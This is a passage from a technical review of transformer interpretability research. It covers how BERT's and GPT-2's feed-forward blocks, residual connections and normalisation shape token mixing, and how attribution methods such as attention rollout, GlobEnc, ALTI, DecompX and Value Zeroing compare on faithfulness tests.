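|---|---|
| 1 | "trans" and "##cend", "soap" and "opera", "outer" and "space" |
| 2 | "latin" and "america", "marshall" and "islands" |
| 3 | "hut" and "##chin", "competitive" and "##ness" |
| 6 | "on" and "behalf", "charged" and "with" |
| 11 | "tiny" and "tiny", "farmers" and "agricultural" |

Feed-forward blocks in the early layers mostly strengthen links between pieces of one word or parts of a fixed phrase. In layers 11 and 12, many of the strengthened pairs are two occurrences of the same word. GPT-2 gave similar results in its early layers, where "stud" gained influence on "ies" and "rather" on "than". Random pairs and random neighbouring pairs had a different mix of categories. Results for film reviews were much the same as for Wikipedia, with small differences in categories such as word pieces and repeated words.

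Feed-forward blocks can also increase how much a context word contributes to the vector at a masked position. In "Tokyo is the capital of [MASK]", the feed-forward network in BERT's last layer increased the contribution of "Tokyo" to the vector at [MASK], which BERT uses to predict the missing word.

In BERT-base, how often two word pieces occur together explains little of how much the network strengthens the link between them. Kobayashi and colleagues computed pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two pieces occur together with how often they would by chance. They counted pieces as occurring together if they shared an article, a sentence or a stretch of 512 tokens. In every layer, the rank correlation between this measure and the amplification was only 0.06 to 0.14.

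This result is a correlation over all pairs of word pieces, which 50 pairs hardly affect. The most amplified pairs may therefore still co-occur often, as "soap opera" and "Marshall Islands" surely do, even if co-occurrence explains little about the rest.

The 50 pairs are also an extreme sample, since the Wikipedia texts contain more than 14 million ordered pairs of different positions. A pair of word pieces that occurs only two or three times can reach the top of the list by chance, because its average is much noisier than that of a common pair. A single annotator, who was also an author, sorted the pairs, so it is unknown how well a second person would have agreed. Some pairs, such as "she" and "teacher" in layer 9, have no obvious category. The examples are good evidence that the network strengthens some word and phrase combinations, but they do not show how much of its total effect this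 accounts for.

### How the rest of the block cancels the change

The residual connection and normalisation undo most of the change that the feed-forward network makes to the map of token mixing. Kobayashi and colleagues compared the map from before the network with the map after each later step. The difference was large after the network, smaller after the residual connection and smaller again after normalisation. GPT-2 has no normalisation at that point, so they used the one at the start of the next layer. Even when normalisation changes the map more than the network does, it can bring the map back towards the original, because much of its change reverses the network's.

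The example with A and B can show both steps. Suppose that the second feed-forward matrix halves the output and that the vectors entering the network reach its inner units unchanged.

| Stage | Part from A | Part from B | B's share of the combined length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the network | (−4, 1) | (1, 3) | 43% |
| Network output | (0, 0.5) | (0, 1.5) | 75% |
| After the residual connection | (−4, 1.5) | (1, 4.5) | 52% |
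| After scaling by (1, ⅔) | (−4, 1) | (1, 3) | 43% |

The residual connection undoes most of the shift, because the carried vector, (−3, 4), is 2.5 times as long as the network's output, (0, 2). The learned scale in layer normalisation then undoes the rest by shrinking the one dimension that the network has changed. (The table leaves out the subtraction of the mean, which would distort an example with only two dimensions, and the shared divisor, which doesn't affect the shares.)

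Real models show both effects, though less clearly. In most layers of BERT-base and GPT-2, the residual connection's vector is more than twice as long as the feed-forward network's output. The gap is narrower in layers 10 and 11 of BERT and in the early layers of GPT-2, which are also among the layers where the network changes the map most.

The effect of normalisation depends on a few outlier dimensions, where the feed-forward output has unusually large values. The learned scale $\gamma$ tends to be small in these dimensions. In the layers where the feed-forward network matters most, the correlation between $\gamma$ and the average size of the output in each dimension was −0.45 to −0.78 in BERT-base and −0.22 to −0.59 in GPT-2. In RoBERTa-large it was only −0.02 to −0.28, but the rank correlation was −0.46 to −0.56, so the relationship exists there but is not linear.

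Kobayashi and colleagues then left out the 1% of dimensions with the smallest $\gamma$, about 8 of 768, and measured the network's effect again. The average change fell from 0.21 to 0.09 in BERT-base and from 0.15 to 0.02 in GPT-2. They suspect that the outliers mark possible changes to the mixture, and that normalisation usually suppresses these changes by shrinking the outliers.

Another explanation is that the outliers dominate the measurement. The Euclidean norm squares every number, so one dimension with a value of 20 contributes more than 767 dimensions with a value of 0.5 combined. A map made from these norms therefore mainly shows which tokens contribute to the outlier dimensions. BERT always applies the residual connection and normalisation before any other component uses the feed-forward output. On this explanation, the feed-forward block changes the mixture modestly, the norms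 exaggerate that change at an intermediate point, and normalisation has little to cancel. The drop to 0.02 in GPT-2 fits this explanation and the flag explanation equally well.

Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that the processing inside a layer may be redundant. This is possible, but a network can do useful work without changing the map. If it turned every token's part of the vector in a new direction and kept the lengths in proportion, the map would stay the same even though the vector had changed completely. Zhao and colleagues measured usefulness more directly and found that their six-layer BERT models performed clearly worse without feed-forward blocks.

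### Feed-forward units as key-value memories

Another line of research studies what the individual inner units respond to and what they add. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, start from the reading of the network as a sum over its inner units, and treat each unit as a memory with two parts. Without the biases, the sum is

$$\mathrm{FF}(z) = \sum_i g(z\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

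The key $k_i$ determines which inputs activate the unit, and the value $v_i$ is its fixed vector.

This account fits well with the analysis by token. The input $z$ is a sum of parts from different tokens, so each part adds its own amount to $z \cdot k_i$. The hypothetical unit that activates only when both "soap" and "opera" are present is a memory whose key matches the combination. If BERT has many such units, they would explain why the parts of a phrase gain influence on each other, although neither study tests this link.

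Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer causal model with 4,096 units per layer. They picked 10 units at random from each layer and, for each unit, found the 25 text openings in the training data that activated it most. Graduate students looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25 openings and found at least one for every unit, with an average of 3.6. These patterns covered 65% to 80% of the openings. In layers 1 to 9, the patterns were mostly superficial, such as texts ending with the word "substitutes". In the upper layers, more of them concerned meaning, such as texts about television programmes.

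One way to test what the values contain is to multiply each one by the model's output matrix and see which token scores highest. In layers 1 to 10, this token almost never matched the next word of the text that activated the unit most. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but more than 96% of the units in these upper layers still failed the test.

A layer's prediction usually combines many units. A typical input activated 10% to 50% of the units in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual unit. The residual connection usually had the larger influence here too. The top prediction of the carried vector mostly stayed the same after the feed-forward block added its output, even when the block's own top prediction was different. When the prediction did change, it rarely changed to the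 block's prediction and more often changed to a third word. This agrees with the long residual vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues measured, although it concerns predictions rather than input tokens.

Geva and colleagues expected their results to hold for BERT but left that to future work. Whether a unit counts as having a pattern also depends on how strict the test is. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, one annotator looked at ten texts for each of 50 units from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The annotator found superficial patterns in 6 units and broader concepts in 8, and could not interpret the other 36. Geva and colleagues' test was easier to pass because it required only 3 similar texts out of 25.

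The same study used a language model to describe when a unit is active and then predict its activity on new texts from that description. The predictions scored 0.71 for Gemma's units and 0.68 for those of a randomly initialised network. The difference was larger for Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.75 against 0.66. Since untrained units can also seem to follow a pattern, a pattern is weak evidence that a unit has learned to store something.

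### Building words from their pieces

Experiments that change a model's internal vectors support the claim that feed-forward networks help to combine the pieces of a word. All of these experiments use causal models.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, split words that are normally one token, such as "eating", into "eat" and "ing". They counted a word as recovered if the hidden vector at the last piece was closer to the whole word's embedding than to any other. Llama 2 7B recovered 85% of the words. When they removed the feed-forward outputs that matched the whole word, which occurred in about 5% of the layers, recovery fell to 18%. Removing the same number of outputs at random had almost no effect.

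Part of that drop follows from the design, because they removed the outputs that looked like the word and then checked whether the result looked like the word. A second test avoids this problem. They split country names and asked for the capital. Accuracy was 88% with nothing removed, 74% after removing random outputs and 41% after removing the outputs that matched the country's name.

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) separated the roles of attention and the feed-forward network using pairs of split words, such as "po" + "or" and "err" + "or", which share their last piece. Llama 2 7B rebuilt "poor" well but not "error". Busigin and Pinter copied the output of one component from the successful run into the failed one and measured how much closer this brought the final vector to "poor". Copying the output of attention in the second layer had the largest effect, closing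 53% of the gap on average.

Other pairs share their first piece, as in "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". For these, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention seems to bring in information about the earlier piece, which the feed-forward block then combines with the current piece. The 53% figure may overstate this combining, since the copied output could also carry information about "lder" alone.

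The same division of labour appeared in twelve causal models from eight families. Models whose attention uses relative distances between tokens completed most of this processing within 1 to 5 layers, while those with learned vectors for absolute positions, like GPT-2, took 5 to 10. BERT also has learned position vectors, and pieces of words are still common among its most amplified pairs in layer 5.

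Busigin and Pinter argue that their results count against a simple look-up of stored words. When they multiplied the feed-forward output by factors from 0 to 4, the quality of the rebuilt word changed smoothly, without a threshold. But scaling an output gives a smooth response however the network produced it, even if it looked up a stored vector in one step. Changing the network's input gradually would be a better test. Geva and colleagues also describe hundreds of memories acting together, which would not necessarily produce a threshold either.

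### Merging feed-forward networks

If the feed-forward networks are redundant, a model should work with fewer of them. Verma, Murray and Duh (2025), in *Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers for Compressed Transformers*, cite the cancellation result as one reason to try this. They replace the feed-forward networks in a run of neighbouring layers with a single average network that these layers share.

Averaging works badly if unit 5 in one layer has the same function as unit 900 in another. The method therefore first reorders the units of each network to match those of the first network in the sequence, using the correlations between their activations. Reordering doesn't change a network's output as long as both matrices are reordered in the same way. After averaging, the method briefly trains the smaller model to recover lost performance.

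| Model and measure | All networks | One third removed | Half removed | Every layer shares one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, perplexity (lower is better) | 16.2 | 17.3 | 18.7 | 21.3 |
| Image classifier, accuracy | 80.3% | 79.2% | 76.3% | 58.1% |
| Chinese–English translation, BLEU | 35.8 | 33.5 | 33.2 | 30.1 |

(In the last column, the translation model keeps one network for reading the source and one for writing the translation.)

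Removing a third of the networks does little harm, and GPT-2 Large still works with a single network for all 36 layers. Reordering matters most when all layers share one network. In that case, the image classifier's accuracy was 58.1% with reordering and 39.0% without it. Verma and colleagues also applied the method to OLMo 7B, a larger causal model. Removing about a third of its networks lowered its score for summarising conversations from 53.7 to 51.6 on ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with a human summary.

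This redundancy differs from the kind that Kobayashi and colleagues suggest. The shared network still runs in every layer, each time on a different input, so merging reduces the number of stored weights but not the amount of processing. A model could pass this test even if every run were essential.

The choice of layers gives little further support for a connection. Before the repair training, the best third of the layers to merge in GPT-2 Large was near the end of the model, which fits the finding that the feed-forward networks in the small GPT-2 change the maps most in early layers. But after the training, three randomly chosen groups of consecutive layers gave perplexities of 17.1, 17.3 and 18.3, so the best group had at most a slight advantage.

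Verma and colleagues also compared layer outputs using centred kernel alignment, a standard similarity score. In all three models, some groups of feed-forward networks had very similar outputs even though attention layers lie between them, while the outputs of the attention layers were mostly unlike each other. The outlier dimensions could explain part of this contrast, because the score gives most weight to the directions in which the vectors vary most. If several networks write large values to the same few dimensions, their outputs will score as similar whatever the other dimensions contain.

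## Testing whether norm-based measures track real influence

A long vector can have little influence, because later layers may not use it and may depend heavily on a short one. Several groups have therefore compared norm-based maps with outside evidence about which words change a model's output. Because a prediction depends on all the layers, they first had to combine the single-layer maps into one for the whole model.

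### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed the method that most of this work builds on. Attention rollout treats each entry in a layer's map as a share of a vector, and multiplies the shares along every path from an input token to a final position. To represent the residual connection, it averages each layer's attention map $W_l$ with a map $I$ in which every token attends only to itself:

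$$A_l = \tfrac{1}{2} W_l + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R = A_L \cdots A_2 A_1$$

Take "river bank" in a model with two layers and one head:

| Layer and position | Weight on "river" | Weight on "bank" | "River" after averaging | "Bank" after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, at "river" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Layer 1, at "bank" | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Layer 2, at "river" | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
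| Layer 2, at "bank" | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Information from "river" can reach the final vector for "bank" by two paths. The "bank" position can receive it in layer 1 and keep it in layer 2, which gives 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Or the "river" position can keep it in layer 1 and pass it to "bank" in layer 2, which gives 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Rollout adds the two, so it attributes 0.42 of the final vector to "river" and the other 0.58 to "bank".

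Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. In a test called blank-out, they replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these drops was 0.29 for raw attention weights and 0.71 for rollout. Rollout did much worse on a DistilBERT model (a smaller version of BERT) fine-tuned to judge sentiment. Its correlation with gradients there was 0.13, compared with 0.09 for raw weights.

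Rollout ignores vector lengths and gives the residual connection a fixed weight of one half, which is too low for BERT. If a token's attention to itself is close to zero, the share that stays in place through all 12 layers is only $0.5^{12}$, or 1/4,096. The same calculation gives about 8% with the preserved share per layer that Kobayashi and colleagues measured in BERT-base.

### Rolling out norms instead of weights

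In *GlobEnc*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) still multiplied maps across layers, as in rollout, but used different maps. They fine-tuned BERT-base on three classification tasks and applied rollout to eight kinds of map, adding the parts of the layer one at a time. From each result they took the row for the final [CLS] vector, which is the classifier's input.

Their yardstick was a gradient-based saliency score for each input token. If $y_c$ is the model's score for the correct class and $e_i$ is the input vector of token $i$, the saliency is

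$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial e_i} \odot e_i \right\rVert$$

These are the average rank correlations between the two orderings of the tokens:

| Map used in the rollout | SST-2 (sentiment) | MNLI (entailment) | HateXplain (hate speech) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Weights, residual fixed at half | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Weights, measured residual | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
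| Norms of attention | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Norms, residual fixed at half | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Norms, measured residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Norms, residual and first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| Norms, residual and both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Both corrections to rollout improve its correlation on SST-2. Using norms instead of weights raises it from −0.11 to 0.44, and adding the measured residual raises it to 0.73. Combining the layers also helps, as the full measure had a correlation of 0.77 when rolled out but only 0.41 in layer 12 alone. The rolled-out correlations levelled off after the first few layers, which suggests that the ranking of words by importance forms early in BERT and changes only slightly in later layers.

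GlobEnc leaves out the direct effect of the feed-forward network, because Modarressi and colleagues had no exact way to split its non-linear function between tokens. The network still affects the divisor in the second normalisation, but all tokens share that divisor, so their proportions do not change.

### How the two normalisations offset each other

The drop from 0.73 to −0.21 is odd, because the first normalisation is a real part of the layer and including it should make the map more accurate. To check whether rollout was to blame, Modarressi and colleagues also tested single layers, using a revised form of Hidden Token Attribution:

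$$c^{l}_{i \leftarrow j} = \left\lVert \frac{\partial e^{l}_i}{\partial e^{l-1}_j} \odot e^{l-1}_j \right\rVert$$

This version multiplies each gradient by the input it refers to, so it accounts for the size of the input, which a gradient alone ignores. In the earlier example, $b = 2 \times 0.1 + 1 \times 10$, the two inputs get credits of 0.2 and 10, the amounts they add to $b$. This version also compares neighbouring layers instead of going back to the input. The calculation took about two hours for 256 short texts, while all the norm-based and weight-based maps together took five seconds. Maps that stopped at the first normalisation again agreed much less well than the others, so rollout did not cause their lower agreement.

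The learned scales of the two normalisations seem to explain this. Each normalisation has a few outlier dimensions, whose scales are at least three standard deviations from the average. These outliers are strongly negatively correlated, so where one scale is unusually small, the other tends to be unusually large. The carried vector passes through both normalisations, so much of the distortion cancels by the end of the layer.

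Suppose a token's own part is (6, 0) and the context part is (0, 2), which gives a context-mixing ratio of 25%. If the first normalisation scales the dimensions by (1, ½), the context part shrinks to (0, 1) and the ratio drops to 14%. If the second scales them by (1, 2), the ratio returns to 25%. Measuring between the two normalisations would therefore understate the mixing in the layer's output.

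Kobayashi and colleagues obtained their figure of 18.8% for BERT-base by measuring at that point, after the first normalisation. Before it, the figure was 22.3%. If the second normalisation fully reversed the first, the higher figure would describe the carried vector better, but both are low enough to support their conclusion that one attention block mixes little. Comparisons between tokens are more likely to be affected, because the order of the tokens changed so much in the GlobEnc experiment. The finding that common words mix more than rare ones, for instance, would be worth testing again after the second normalisation.

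The 18.8% figure is still correct for the mixture that enters the feed-forward network, because that network takes its input from between the two normalisations. Modarressi and colleagues also present the cancellation as speculation. They measured the scales and the correlations but did not test the effect of changing the scales.

### Long vectors that cancel

A norm measures a vector's length but not its direction. Suppose three tokens contribute (0, 5), (0, −5) and (3, 0), so that the output is (3, 0). Norm-based analysis assigns 38% of the influence to each of the first two tokens and 23% to the third, although the first two contributions cancel and the output equals the third.

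*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) gives two reasons to think this matters in practice. BERT's hidden vectors tend to point in similar directions, but the parts contributed by individual tokens point in many different directions, especially in the first layers. Outlier dimensions can also dominate the Euclidean norm.

Their method, ALTI, uses the same exact split of the attention block but measures how close each part $T_j$ lies to the whole output $y$. It uses Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences in each dimension:

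$$c_j = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert y - T_j\rVert_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\; \lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert y - T_k\rVert_1\big)}$$

In the example, the first two parts are each at distance 8 from the output, which is more than the output's length of 3, so ALTI assigns them zero contribution and attributes the whole output to the third token. It then multiplies the maps across layers, as rollout does.

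Distance can also mislead, because it gives too little credit to a vector that overshoots the sum. Suppose three tokens contribute (5, 0), (−4, 0) and (1, 0), which add up to (2, 0). ALTI gives all the credit to the third token, even though without the first token the sum would be (−3, 0), which points the opposite way.

To compare methods, Ferrando and colleagues removed words from the input of fine-tuned models. Comprehensiveness is the average fall in the predicted class's probability after removing the 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of tokens that a method ranks highest, so a larger fall is better. Sufficiency is the fall when only those tokens remain, so a smaller fall is better. These are the results for BERT:

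| Method | Sentiment, top tokens removed | Sentiment, only top tokens kept | Verb agreement, top tokens removed | Verb agreement, only top tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.074 | 0.270 | 0.108 | 0.292 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.125 | 0.251 | 0.178 |
| Gradient times input | 0.199 | 0.080 | 0.279 | 0.149 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.084 | 0.315 | 0.171 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.372 | 0.088 |

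ALTI's lead comes mostly from measuring distance to the output, and little from using Manhattan distance. On the sentiment test, a version with Euclidean distance scored 0.300 for comprehensiveness, while plain norms scored 0.134. But those norms included only the first normalisation, which was the worst choice in the GlobEnc experiment. ALTI also includes only the first, but adding the second made almost no difference to it. The offset between the normalisations therefore seems to be mainly a problem for norms.

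ALTI's token rankings were also more consistent than those of the gradient methods across ten copies of BERT that started from different random weights and were fine-tuned on the same task.

### Carrying whole vectors through the model

Rollout reduces each token's contribution to a single number before passing it to the next layer, which hides cancellation between paths. In the "river bank" example, the two paths from "river" had shares of 0.24 and 0.18, which rollout added to get 0.42. If the vectors arriving by the two paths pointed in opposite directions, most of the contribution would cancel, but rollout would still give 0.42 because it adds positive shares.

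In *DecompX*, their follow-up to GlobEnc, Modarressi and colleagues keep the vectors. At the start, each position's vector belongs entirely to its own token. Every layer then works on the separate parts:

1. Attention adds up the parts that belong to the same input token across all positions, using the model's actual weights.
2. The residual connection adds each token's old part to its new one, and normalisation uses one divisor for all of them.
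3. In the feed-forward network, each inner unit multiplies every token's contribution by the same factor, the unit's output divided by its input.
4. The learned constants go to the tokens in proportion to how strongly each token's part aligns with them, in either direction.

Step 3 matches the later analysis of feed-forward blocks by Kobayashi and colleagues, but they keep the constants as a separate contribution.

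After the last layer, DecompX sends the parts of the [CLS] vector through the classifier in the same way. This gives each token a positive or negative number for each class, and the tokens' numbers for a class add up to the model's score for that class.

Modarressi and colleagues tested the method by replacing a growing share of the highest-ranked tokens with [MASK]. The table shows how much the probability of BERT's predicted class fell on average, so higher is better. The last two rows are versions of DecompX, each with one part left out.

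| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| GlobEnc with feed-forward networks | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| DecompX without feed-forward networks | 0.494 | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| DecompX without the classifier | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |

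DecompX also did best when most of the text was removed. With only the top 10% of tokens left, accuracy on SST-2 fell by 2.6 points from 92.9%. It fell by 7.3 points with the best of the other vector-based methods and by 15.6 points with the best gradient method.

Adding feed-forward networks helped GlobEnc only slightly. In DecompX they mattered more on three of the tasks, but leaving them out changed nothing on QNLI, which pairs questions with possible answers. These results fit the evidence that the rest of the block cancels much of the network's effect on the mixture, and suggest that the remaining effect can still influence a decision.

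Including the classifier made the largest difference on every task. Without it, DecompX ranks tokens by the norms of their parts in the final [CLS] vector. On SST-2 this version did worse than GlobEnc, even though it carried whole vectors through all 12 layers. The classifier uses only a few directions of the [CLS] vector, so a token whose part is long but lies mostly in other directions can change the vector a lot and barely affect the decision. Norm-based analysis may therefore describe fairly well how BERT builds its vectors but poorly identify which tokens influence its predictions.

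### Value Zeroing

All these methods split a vector into parts after the model has computed it. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues, 2023) describes Value Zeroing, which changes the calculation instead. To measure how much "river" contributes to "bank" in one layer, Value Zeroing sets the value vectors of "river" to zero in every head and runs the rest of the layer as usual. The score is the cosine distance between the new output vector at "bank" and the original one.

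The method does not change the queries, keys or attention weights, so the result shows the effect of losing "river" separately from any change in attention. Deleting the word would mix the two effects. The score compares outputs of the full layer, so it includes the feed-forward block and both normalisations without needing a rule for dividing up their effects.

Value Zeroing also leaves the residual connection intact, so zeroing a token's own value vector removes only its attention to itself. The method can therefore compare context tokens, but it can't show how much of a word remains in its own vector. Mohebbi and colleagues object to the context-mixing ratio because the residual dominates it and already carries context from earlier layers. The ratio still validly measures the balance between old and new material within one block.

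They tested the method on sentences from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar. In "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", the model has to choose between "do" and "does", and only "pictures" determines which is correct. BERT chose correctly 96% of the time before fine-tuning and 99% after. A good measure should therefore give "pictures" a high score at the masked position.

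Raw attention weights gave the deciding word even lower scores than random scoring did. Norms of attention alone did much better. Adding the residual and the first normalisation made BERT appear to ignore the deciding word, presumably because the masked position's own contribution made up nearly the whole score. Value Zeroing scored the deciding word higher than the other context-mixing measures did at every layer.

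Mohebbi and colleagues then ran two further checks. One was whether a measure rises in the layers where a classifier can more easily read singular or plural from the masked position's vector. The other was blank-out, this time with the scores rolled out over all layers. These are the rank correlations before and after fine-tuning:

| Measure | Ease of reading number, before | After | Blank-out, before | After |
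|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Norms of attention | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Norms, residual and first normalisation | 0.12 | 0.17 | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.12 | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| ALTI | −0.01 | −0.12 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Gradient times input | −0.96 | −0.99 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

(For the first check, GlobEnc and ALTI ran on single layers without rollout.)

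The first check is weak evidence because grammatical number becomes steadily easier to decode in deeper layers. Any measure that rises over the 12 layers will correlate with it, and any that falls will correlate negatively. Mohebbi and colleagues take the −0.96 as a sign that gradients are unreliable for single layers, but a correct gradient should fall at "pictures" in later layers, because the prediction no longer depends on the vector there once the masked position has collected the word's number.

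Value Zeroing correlated best with blank-out scores, but only at 0.26 and 0.31. In the *DecompX* paper, Modarressi and colleagues report that it performed poorly on RoBERTa in sentiment and entailment tasks, although they allow that differences in set-up may have contributed. They attribute part of the poor performance to rollout and also criticise blank-out itself. In "The movie was great and amusing", removing either "great" or "amusing" alone hardly changes the predicted sentiment, so blank-out gives both words low scores. Value Zeroing also removes one token at a time and would miss the same kind of redundancy. Researchers still use it to trace single layers, as in *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024).

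### Problems with the yardsticks

Researchers call a measure faithful if it reflects how the model reaches its output, and plausible if it matches what people expect. Nobody knows the true contributions inside BERT, so every test of faithfulness relies on a substitute for them.

Gradients are the most questionable standard. In the removal tests by Ferrando and colleagues, ALTI did better than gradient times input, the score used as the standard for GlobEnc. If ALTI's rankings really are more accurate, comparing them with gradients would make the improvement look like error. GlobEnc's correlation of 0.77 with gradients shows that it reproduces gradient results with little computation, and its removal scores were close to those of gradient times input.

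Different gradient scores can also give conflicting results. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) used 29,000 natural sentences to test whether a method ranks a verb's subject among its top two tokens when a model chooses between the singular and plural verb. In BERT-base, the plain gradient succeeded 77.5% of the time and gradient times input 29.2%, against 8% for random scores. This doesn't directly discredit the GlobEnc standard, because Arras and colleagues added up the products of gradient and input, so positive and negative ones cancelled, while Modarressi and colleagues took their norm. In the ALTI tests, the norm version performed almost the same as the plain gradient.

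A grammatical subject provides a standard that doesn't depend on any model. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) had criticised the original rollout tests for lacking such a standard. But a model may get the verb right by using some other word, and a faithful measure would then fail the test. The BLiMP sentences reduce this risk because only one word in each indicates the answer. The labels can also be wrong, as Arras and colleagues found in an earlier benchmark that had marked the first subject in each sentence even when it belonged to a different verb. With the right subjects, the score of ALTI-Logit, an extension of ALTI, rose from about 0.60 to 0.81 on GPT-2.

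Removing words tests influence more directly, but it produces text unlike the model's training data. A fall in probability may then reflect the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of an important word. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem in its definition of faithfulness, which requires that the scores predict the effect of changing the input and that the model was trained on inputs changed in that way. By this standard, replacing words with [MASK] suits BERT better than deleting them, though BERT's training masks only about 12% of tokens, far fewer than harsher tests mask.

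The result of a faithfulness test can depend on how words are removed. *ICE* (2026) compared deleting words with replacing them with retrieved text. For Hindi, replacement raised GPT-2's faithfulness score from 65.4% to 68.8%, but Llama 3.1's score fell to 35.1%, low enough for the study to call the attributions anti-faithful. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) found another flaw in tests that keep each word with a probability based on its attribution score. Methods that gave higher scores overall kept more of the text, which made the comparison unfair. When the study held the expected amount of retained text constant, the methods beat random scores only if at least about half of the text remained.

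### Recent evaluations on larger models

In tests on causal models, no method has been clearly best. Arras and colleagues found that ALTI-Logit performed best on GPT-2 small, where it put the subject in the top two 86.7% of the time. On Llama 3.2 1B it did so only 69.0% of the time, compared with 88.4% for AttnLRP, which passes the prediction score backwards through the network. They could not explain why the order changed. They did not test ALTI-Logit on BERT because BERT normalises after each addition, which would have required a substantial redesign of the method.

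Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, compared a wider range of methods on Llama 3.1 8B. They replaced the input vectors of chosen tokens with zeros and measured the probability of the correct next token. The total score is that probability when only the top tokens remain, minus the probability when the top tokens are gone, combined over different numbers of tokens:

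| Method | Recalling facts | Answering from a passage | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Attention weights, averaged | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Information Flow Routes | −4.3 | 12.4 | −0.5 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Rollout did worse than a simple average of attention weights on all three tasks. Abnar and Zuidema had warned of this problem in causal models. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones, so multiplying the attention maps shifts more and more of the total weight towards the start of the text. Attention sinks on the first token would increase this shift.

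The BERT results make the success of plain attention weights more surprising. The test may partly explain it, because it used zero vectors, which were never among Llama's inputs in training. The comparison also did not include GlobEnc, ALTI or DecompX. Information Flow Routes, which shares an author with ALTI, did worse than random on two tasks.

The new method came first on all three tasks, but papers that introduce a method usually report that it beats the alternatives. *DePass* (2025), which also carries separate parts through the whole model, reported better removal results than its rivals on several Llama and Qwen models. In the comparison by Jantsch and colleagues, however, DePass scored below averaged attention weights throughout and far below random on sentiment. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) is unusual in not claiming a win, arguing that a higher score does not mean a better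 method when there is no ground truth.

A practical test has even reversed the order of GlobEnc and DecompX. Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues (2025), in *FRUGALPROMPT*, used both methods on BERT-sized models to decide which words to cut from prompts for larger models. These are the results for OpenAI's o3-mini with half of each prompt removed:

| Words kept | Sentiment accuracy | Maths problems solved |
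|---|---|---|
| All | 95.7% | 96.1% |
| Top half by GlobEnc | 93.2% | 33.2% |
| Top half by DecompX | 64.1% | 53.3% |

With a random half of the words, o3-mini scored about 89% on sentiment, so the words that DecompX ranked highest were much less useful to it than words picked by chance. Raiyan and colleagues did not check whether the words that influence BERT's decisions also influence those of the larger models. DecompX traces one model's decision through to its classifier, which could make its scores harder to transfer to other models than GlobEnc's broader scores.
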